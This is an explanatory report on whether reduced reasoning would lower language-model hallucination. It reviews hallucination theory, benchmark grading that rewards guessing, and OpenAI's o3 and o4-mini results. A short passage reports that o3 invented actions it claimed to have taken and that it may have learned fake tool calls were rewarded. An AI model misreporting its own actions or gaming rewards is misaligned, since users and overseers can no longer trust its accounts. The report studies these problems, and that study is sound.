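# Would weaker reasoning make language models hallucinate less?

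## What hallucination and reasoning mean, and three ways to give up reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, a word or part of a word at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A prediction can be fluent but false, and its wording may not show that it is false. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true, including a claim that its source text does not support. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to systems older than chatbots, which translated text, summarised documents or turned tables of data into prose, and sometimes wrote fluent sentences with no basis in the input.

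Since 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which they train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models do much better at mathematics and programming. Whether they are also more truthful became a prominent question in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reasoned better than its predecessor but made more false claims. Researchers still disagree about the general pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a dispute over models that went through the full sequence of training stages. If reasoning does cause fabrication, a developer might make a model more truthful by giving up some of its reasoning. Whether this would work depends a good deal on which falsehoods the developer wants to reduce and how they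 weaken the model's reasoning.

### Four kinds of false output

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a wrong fact recalled from memory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title that sounded like computer science and named a different university. None gave the right title or year. Only one of the chatbots, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model.

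Models can make this sort of error even when they can recall the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions, each giving a description that fitted two scientists and then adding a fact that ruled one out. Eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked for the relevant facts separately. Less reasoning seems unlikely to prevent such mistakes.

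A summary can contradict its source or add to it. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary contradicts it by claiming that the regulator rejected the vaccine. If a summary instead gave the price of a dose, and the article gave no price, the claim would not contradict the article, but it would be unsupported even if it were true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls output that conflicts with real-world facts a factuality hallucination, and output that departs from the text or instructions the user supplied a faithfulness hallucination. Both terms are widely used.

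*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training data. If a model's training data ended in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. Most tests that compare models don't make this distinction and mark the answer wrong.

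Some questions have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) took competition mathematics problems and removed information needed to solve them. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. If the list starts at 1, it must run to 69 and the erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues deleted the starting point. A model then assumed, without any basis in the problem, that the list held eighteen numbers, and answered 37. Both 37 and 7 fit the remaining conditions.

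The last kind concerns tools, the software functions that let a model search the web or read a clock. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models no tools and asked them for the current time in Park Forest Village. Some models invented a function called get_current_time and its output.

To stay truthful, a summariser can leave out the extra sentence, but a model that lacks the dissertation title, the start of the list or the clock has to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention.

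### Where reasoning enters a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in that text aren't labeled true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. The result, called a base model, has learned grammar and many facts, along with whatever errors the text contained, and its knowledge stops at the date when the text collection ended.

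Post-training turns the base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that responds to users. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Kalai and colleagues note that reducing hallucinations is often one of the aims. The scoring can also work against this aim. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, training on human feedback makes models prone to agree with the user, which is a drawback when they are used to check facts.

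Reasoning training is post-training aimed at problems that take several steps. Typically a program checks only the final answer. Shi and colleagues, for instance, drew on a set of 40,307 competition problems and gave a reward of one for a correct solution and zero for a wrong one or for answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem. The common recipe, which the Chinese company DeepSeek established with its R1 model, is to fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Developers can also skip the second step and fine-tune a smaller model on text that a reasoning model wrote, which is known as distillation. Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. Hu, Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which the base model caught up with its reasoning-trained version once it had enough attempts at each problem, and others in which the trained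 model found solutions that the base model never did. So a model without reasoning training may still be able to reason.

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. Ordinary models will write one if the user asks them to think step by step, while reasoning models write a much longer one by default. The chain may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues reports that final answers sometimes contradict the chain that precedes them, and that in controlled tasks models have reached correct answers through invalid steps. A false claim that first appears in the chain may therefore have originated elsewhere.

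### Three ways to give up reasoning

A developer can leave out reasoning training and release the model after ordinary post-training. This choice affects the model's weights, so it could affect every answer. To estimate its effect, researchers tend to compare existing pairs of models. Yin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant from Alibaba, with a Qwen model of similar size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These pairs usually differ in other ways too, such as the examples used in fine-tuning.

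Users can also keep the trained model and switch its reasoning off, or cut it short, when they run it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have a thinking mode that the user can turn on and off. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, has separate entries for the same model at different effort settings. Changing the setting leaves the weights unchanged, so any tendency to guess that the model learned from reasoning training may remain. The switch also does not always work as labelled. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety report it publishes with a model) lists fast models and thinking models under separate names, so comparing them means comparing two different models. Hu, Gu and colleagues add that some reasoning models keep deliberating after being told to answer directly.

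The mildest option is to restrict the form of the answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows an example of the prompt for the AA-Omniscience test, which tells the model to "answer with JUST the answer no explanation". A reasoning model can still produce thousands of words of hidden reasoning first, so a short answer doesn't mean the model reasoned little. The prompt also tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. If the model then gave fewer false answers, we couldn't tell whether the brevity or the permission to decline was the cause.

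These interventions could have different effects on the blackboard problem. A model that never had reasoning training might not get far enough into the algebra to produce a convincing wrong number, or it might guess one immediately. A reasoning model with its thinking switched off could still give a number, because only numbers earned a reward in training, and it would have lost the steps in which it might have noticed that a condition is missing. A model told to reply with only a number can't mention the missing condition without breaking that instruction.

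### Counting false answers

Reports calculate "the hallucination rate" with different denominators, and the choice of denominator can change which model has the lower rate. In an invented test of 100 questions, Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and declines 5. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong and declines 40. Model C gets far more right than either, with 80 right, 15 wrong and 5 declined.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
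|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| Error rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 45/95 = 47% | 15/60 = 25% | 15/95 = 16% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 45/50 = 90% | 15/55 = 27% | 15/20 = 75% |

B and C each produce a third as many falsehoods as A, C because it has more knowledge and B because it attempts fewer questions. B's coverage, the share of questions it attempts, is 60%, against 95% for A. It gives five fewer right answers than A and thirty fewer wrong ones. B would rank last on the many tests that use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

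All three ways of counting falsehoods are in use. Yin and colleagues divide by every item in the test, as does *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark. Bang and colleagues divide by attempts. Artificial Analysis divides by the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. That last figure is useful because it measures how readily a model answers when it does not have the answer, but it can be high even for a model that is seldom wrong. For example, a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

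Graders also have to decide what counts as wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents a test of 4,326 short factual questions. On this test, an answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect even if the model hedges it, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A separate measurement, calibration, takes hedges into account. It is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct.

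Real models differ much as A and B do. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, the reasoning model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Among non-reasoning models, Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o got about 53% right and 43% wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B got 32% right and 12% wrong and declined more than half the questions. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore vary widely in how readily they guess, so you can't tell much from a low hallucination rate alone about whether a model reasons.

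The claim that less reasoning brings less hallucination depends on whether reasoning causes false answers. Successive models also differ in their data, size and training rewards, and any of these could cause a rise in falsehoods. Early evidence suggested that reasoning might reduce hallucination instead. In 2024, OpenAI found that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined SimpleQA questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, and suggested that reasoning may have helped them recognise what they did not know. But these models also differed in more than reasoning, so the most informative experiments change the reasoning and hold the rest fixed.

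The other question is what the model lost when it gave fewer false answers. Some of the loss appears in the same test, as correct answers the model no longer gives. But a developer who removed reasoning training and then checked the model only on SimpleQA would not learn how much mathematical or programming skill it had lost.

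## The birthday question: why training itself produces fabrication

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, for Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked for the day and month, and told the model to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could correct this, but developers mostly judge models by tests on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature* and adds an experiment. If the argument is right, much hallucination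 has little to do with how well a model reasons.

### From recognising true statements to producing them

A model that produces only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to turn a question about generating text into one about classifying it, a problem statisticians understand much better.

They start with all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into valid texts and errors. Then they define a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item. Any language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to call a text valid when the model gives it a probability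 above 1/|E|. For any base model, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the rule mislabels. |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two comes from the way the test mixes its items. If the rule accepts a false text, the model must generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the rule's error rate on the test. The rule can also reject true texts when the model gives them too little probability. If the model still gives roughly the right total probability to all the texts below the threshold, the probability missing from the true ones must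 go to false ones.

The term |V|/|E| matters when a question has few wrong answers. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. On a true-or-false question it would cancel the bound, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, and a model has never seen the birthdays of a certain group of people. It gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. Every date then falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. The rule therefore labels every false item correctly and every true item wrongly, a misclassification rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

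### Why a calibrated model has to guess

The bound would be harmless if δ were large, so the argument depends on showing that pretraining makes it small. δ is the difference between the share of the training text that the model gives a probability above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that it does. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking a weather forecaster. On the days when she put the chance of rain above some level, her average forecast should match how often it rained. δ is a weak test of calibration because it uses only one threshold. A model that had learned nothing about the language and gave every text the same probability would pass it.

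In pretraining, developers minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. The less probability a model gives a text, the more that text adds to the average. If a model puts too little total probability on the texts above the threshold, raising all of those probabilities by the same small factor, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would lower the cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of this improvement is exactly δ. Training that has reached a minimum therefore leaves δ at zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

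A base model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a terrible predictor of text, so pretraining would push it away from that reply. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem either. A calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text for a given kind of question. Those admissions reflect what the writers did not know, which has no particular connection to what the model does not know.

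### Facts that appear once

Einstein's birthday appears many times in a large body of text, while other people's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues call a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data a singleton. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

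The share of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts it has never seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation would be something new from the share of observations so far that had occurred only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only ones of their species, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet recorded. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays it gives only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays it never gives. The model has to guess on those, though it may well have memorised the birthdays given once.

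The exact bound subtracts the two correction terms above and another for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples the sampling term is about 1.5 percentage points, so if the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated model must have an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples that minimum drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

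Besides error-free training text, the proof assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. It also assumes that the answers are arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text, varied phrasing and unfamiliar questions to increase fabrication. But many real facts follow patterns that a model can learn, which makes fabrication less likely.

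The bound also leaves some well-known fabrications unexplained. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination on facts that tend to appear more than once. Their examples were references to books and articles, which models were notorious for inventing. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than a database would. That seems plausible, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee truthfulness.

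Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records each. Every record gave an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The relationship also held in language models fine-tuned on short biographies.

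Miao and Kearns then deliberately made their models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, although the effect was statistically significant in only six of the eight configurations they tried. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for its journal, so it is not an entirely independent test, and results from models this small may not carry over to a chatbot. Still, Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by changing how often facts appeared in the training data, without changing the models' reasoning.

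Other theorists have since refined the earlier theorem. *Innovation* (2026) separates two of its consequences: a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once unseen facts are common enough, and it hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The paper strengthens the first result and adds new lower bounds on the rate.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

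All of this concerns base models, and developers can train a model further before releasing it. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk on their work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. A post-trained model can give up calibration and decline to respond whenever it lacks the answer.

The way developers score models favors guessing over abstaining. Under binary grading, an abstention scores zero, while an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. However uncertain a model is, some answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This holds for a model of any size, with or without reasoning or access to search.

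Kalai and colleagues checked how common such grading is by looking at ten influential tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH and Omni-MATH (competition problems), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions in dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that does not help the user is supposed to get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a partly fabricated answer may outscore an honest refusal.

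Most of these tests measure mathematics, science, programming or multi-step problem solving. A developer who uses them to choose between versions of a reasoning model therefore also selects for guessing. Reasoning training often rewards answers according to the same kind of scoring, as did the mathematics training that Shi and colleagues studied. Reasoning skill and false answers could rise together under such scoring without one causing the other.

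The experiment in the *Nature* version shows what a developer would see on a leaderboard after trying to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues ran four reasoning models on all of SimpleQA. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives right and wrong answers as shares of all questions. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

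| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost some right answers, because an answer can be correct even when a second attempt disagrees with it. On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, all four would have scored lower. The models became more truthful without having to reason less, and the method relies on extra computation.

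These results support the claim about incentives, but they don't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from leaderboards. Measuring that would require training the same model under different scoring rules and comparing the results. Developers can also ignore the leaderboards, or state the penalty for a wrong answer in the test itself, which is the remedy Kalai and colleagues favour.

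### What reasoning can and cannot repair

The proof makes no assumption about how a model arrives at its probabilities. Removing reasoning wouldn't add the missing birthdays to the training data or change the scoring, so both sources of fabrication would remain. Adding reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts either. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, without a web search. Each gave a specific but wrong expansion, including DeepSeek, which answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" with its thinking mode switched on.

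Reasoning does help with another kind of error, which occurs when a model is badly suited to its task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" and ignores "She", so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about men and women are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much training text it has.

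Counting letters is a modern equivalent. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots without extended reasoning gave answers as high as 7. They probably failed because models read text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought, checked each letter and correctly counted one D. Assuming that V3 and R1 had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. This is one small task, but the mechanism is clear enough that a developer who removed the reasoning would expect the wrong counts to return.

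There are also questions that no practical amount of reasoning can settle. If someone asks for the contents of a securely encrypted message without providing the key, every specific answer is a guess, and the only reliable response is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that cannot break the code will nearly always produce a false decryption if its training text always answered such requests with a decryption.

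Kalai and colleagues write that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. Asked a question in Māori, a model with no Māori can simply decline, whereas one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. But the small model avoids falsehoods here only if it does decline, and it then answers no questions in Māori at all. If its developer trained it under binary grading, the training would reward it for inventing an answer, and it would be wrong more often than the larger model.

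### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can be free of hallucination. It defines a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it fails to reproduce that output for some question. The argument uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

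A table could have a row for every model in some list, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question, with each cell holding one model's answer to one question. If we define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal, then every model in the table is wrong about at least one question. Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, which creates a world where every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The result holds for any computable model, whatever its design or training data.

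Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that such a system must be badly calibrated as a model of language, so pretraining would not produce it, but a developer could easily build one.

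Both arguments are sound, and they conflict mainly because they treat abstention differently. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the true answer is something else. This report counts only false statements presented as true, which excludes "I don't know". Xu and colleagues show that no model can answer every possible question correctly, which does not imply that every model must hallucinate in this report's sense. Their proof also chooses the correct answers to differ from the models' answers, so it reveals little about how often a model would be wrong on questions people ask. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also argues for inevitability. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts it but argues that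 the rate can be made very small.

The database with a calculator is an extreme case of giving up reasoning to gain truthfulness. It does almost no reasoning and tells no falsehoods, but it is the instruction to say "I don't know" that keeps it truthful. Without that instruction, it would need some other response to nearly every question.

### Truthfulness and breadth

The database avoids falsehoods by outputting very little, and theorists have separately studied whether some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary picks a hidden language, meaning a set of valid strings, and shows its members to a generator one at a time. The generator never sees an example marked as invalid. From some point on, it must produce only new strings that belong to the hidden language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan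 proved that a generator can do this even when the adversary chooses the least helpful examples, although identifying the hidden language is impossible in general.

Their method achieves this by repeatedly narrowing its guess to more restrictive sets. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that this eventually ensures valid output but may confine it to a tiny part of the language. Suppose the examples so far are 12, 24 and 60. The hidden set might be the multiples of 12, the multiples of 6 or all the even numbers. If the generator sticks to multiples of 12, its output will be valid in all three cases, but if the set is the even numbers, it will leave out five sixths of them.

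Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better method could avoid this loss. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (*On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024) and, independently, Charikar and Pabbaraju (*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, 2024) found that in general it could not. For many collections of languages, a generator that goes beyond its examples will either produce invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) reached the same conclusion for all the formal definitions of breadth in that earlier work.

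Those definitions require a generator to cover essentially the whole language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a generator can be both valid in the long run and reasonably broad if it needs to cover only some positive fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers generators that may keep making some errors. For every hallucination rate, it finds a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. When a higher rate allows more breadth remains an open question.

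In this theory, a generator becomes more valid by giving up some of the range of what it can produce, and reasoning skill is not a factor. The theorems describe infinite sets of strings and long-run behaviour, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how many right answers would be lost for a given cut in falsehoods. They do suggest that some trade-off of this sort would remain however well or badly the model reasoned.

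A developer might instead try to build caution into pretraining. Vempala told IBM Think that one could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction of the next word, but warned that this might have undesirable consequences. Researchers do not fully understand why the standard objective works so well for producing whole documents, so they cannot rule out that a different one would make the model worse overall. If it did, the developer would have no obvious way to choose which abilities suffered.

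## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: better reasoning, more false claims about people

If tests reward guessing, a model can get better at them while making more false statements. OpenAI's figures for o3 and o4-mini seem to show this. OpenAI released the two reasoning models on 16 April 2025, along with a system card (OpenAI, 2025). They did well at mathematics, programming and science, and could search the web or run Python code while working through a problem. But on a test of facts about people, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

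A New York Times report brought the problem to a wide audience in May. According to a summary in IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), AI companies had steadily reduced such errors for more than two years, but their new reasoning systems were reversing the trend, with hallucination rates as high as 79% on one test. That figure matches o4-mini's result on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

### What the PersonQA figures show

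PersonQA, the test on which o3 did much worse than o1, pairs questions about people with publicly available facts that answer them. OpenAI developed it in-house. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could find no further details of the test and wasn't sure that the change from o1 to o3 deserved dozens of headlines.

OpenAI reports an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model but doesn't say what the hallucination rate is a share of. If both were shares of the questions a model attempted, they should add up to about 100%. On PersonQA they add up to much less, so they are probably shares of all questions. If so, the last column of the table, which is 100% minus both rates, shows roughly how often each model declined to answer.

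| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

o3 got 12 more of every 100 PersonQA questions right than o1 did, and 17 more wrong. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more correct claims and more false ones. The remaining questions, 37 in 100 for o1 and 8 in 100 for o3, apparently went unanswered, which fits this explanation.

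Suppose that o3 had kept all of o1's answers, right and wrong, and attempted 29 more questions. It would have got 12 of those 29 right, or 41%, whereas o1 got 47 of its 63 attempts right, or 75%. We would expect lower accuracy on the extra questions if o1 had declined the ones it was least likely to get right. The share of attempts that were false would then rise from 25% to 36%, even though o3 still got right every question that o1 did. This is only one way the totals could have arisen, since the two models surely differed on many individual questions. It also doesn't explain why o3 attempted more questions, and OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" to understand the cause.

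The shift was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 gave 2 more right answers per 100 questions than o1 and 7 more wrong ones. Under binary grading, o3 would score higher than o1 on both tests.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. That explains why it got only a fifth of the SimpleQA questions right, but not why it attempted nearly all of them. Size alone doesn't explain its PersonQA result well either. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.8% on that test, less than a third of o4-mini's.

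Comparing reasoning models with ordinary models shows even less of a pattern. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) reports PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. From lowest to highest, the order is o3-mini, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, so two reasoning models did better than both ordinary models and two did worse. The models differ in many ways, but if reasoning alone made a model invent facts about people, it would be odd for o1 to have about half of GPT-4o's rate.

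The same article reports a test in which models summarise about 1,000 public documents. GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries, GPT-4.5 in 1.2%, and o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, in 0.8%. The documents supply the facts, so these figures are little guide to how a model behaves when it lacks them. They do show how much the apparent effect of reasoning can depend on the test.

### Invented actions and possible causes

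Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that o3 also invented actions it claimed to have taken while trying to solve tasks. Missing training data can't explain these claims the way it can explain a wrong birthday, because pretraining text couldn't record whether the model ran a program a minute ago.

Users complained as well. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Peter Wildeford, who found o3 smarter than any other model he had used. In about ten hours of use, he caught it inventing clearly false facts three times, and once it put such a fact into an email it was drafting for him. Reports like this can't show how much more often o3 invented facts than earlier models did.

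NDTV's *OpenAI's Reasoning Models Are "Hallucinating" And Creators Have No Idea Why* quotes Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, as suggesting that the reinforcement learning behind the o-series "may amplify issues that are usually mitigated (but not fully erased)" by ordinary post-training. His hypothesis does not specify a mechanism, but one possibility is that OpenAI rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. That would encourage guessing, and the model could lose some of the caution it had learned earlier.

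*OpenAI's o3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, offers a more specific guess about the cause of the invented actions. OpenAI may have rewarded the model for successful tool calls, and a fake call may sometimes have passed as a real one. The model would then have learned that pretending to use a tool can be rewarded.

Both guesses attribute the false claims to the rewards used in reasoning training, and neither implies that writing a longer chain of thought makes a model less truthful. If they are right, o3 might still make more false claims even with its reasoning switched off after training. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the training to check, because the system card describes it only as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

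OpenAI rejected the broader conclusion. Company spokesperson Gaby Raila told the New York Times that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but o1's PersonQA result supports the claim. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a post on a personal blog, also questions whether reasoning is to blame, noting that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had come to refuse less and hallucinate more too. The post suggests that OpenAI had tuned its recent models to be overconfident.

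Raila's statement is compatible with Chowdhury's hypothesis. The usual way of training models to reason might produce more false claims, even though reasoning itself need not. If so, a developer who wanted to reduce hallucination would have reason to change the training rewards before giving up any reasoning.

### Two reasoning models with similar accuracy

OpenAI published better evidence for its position in September 2025. Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

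| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini and its successor gave about the same number of right answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. When o4-mini didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, while its successor did so a third of the time. Over the 4,326 questions, the successor gave about 2,100 fewer wrong answers and about 90 fewer right ones.

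Assuming that the two models had learned roughly the same facts, the newer one also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. If o4-mini had skipped 52% of the questions at random, its share of right answers would have dropped to about 12%. The newer model declined that many and still got 22% right. Even so, more than half of the answers it did give were false.

On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, o4-mini would beat gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points. If the leaderboard deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead, with 20.7 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's 20.25.

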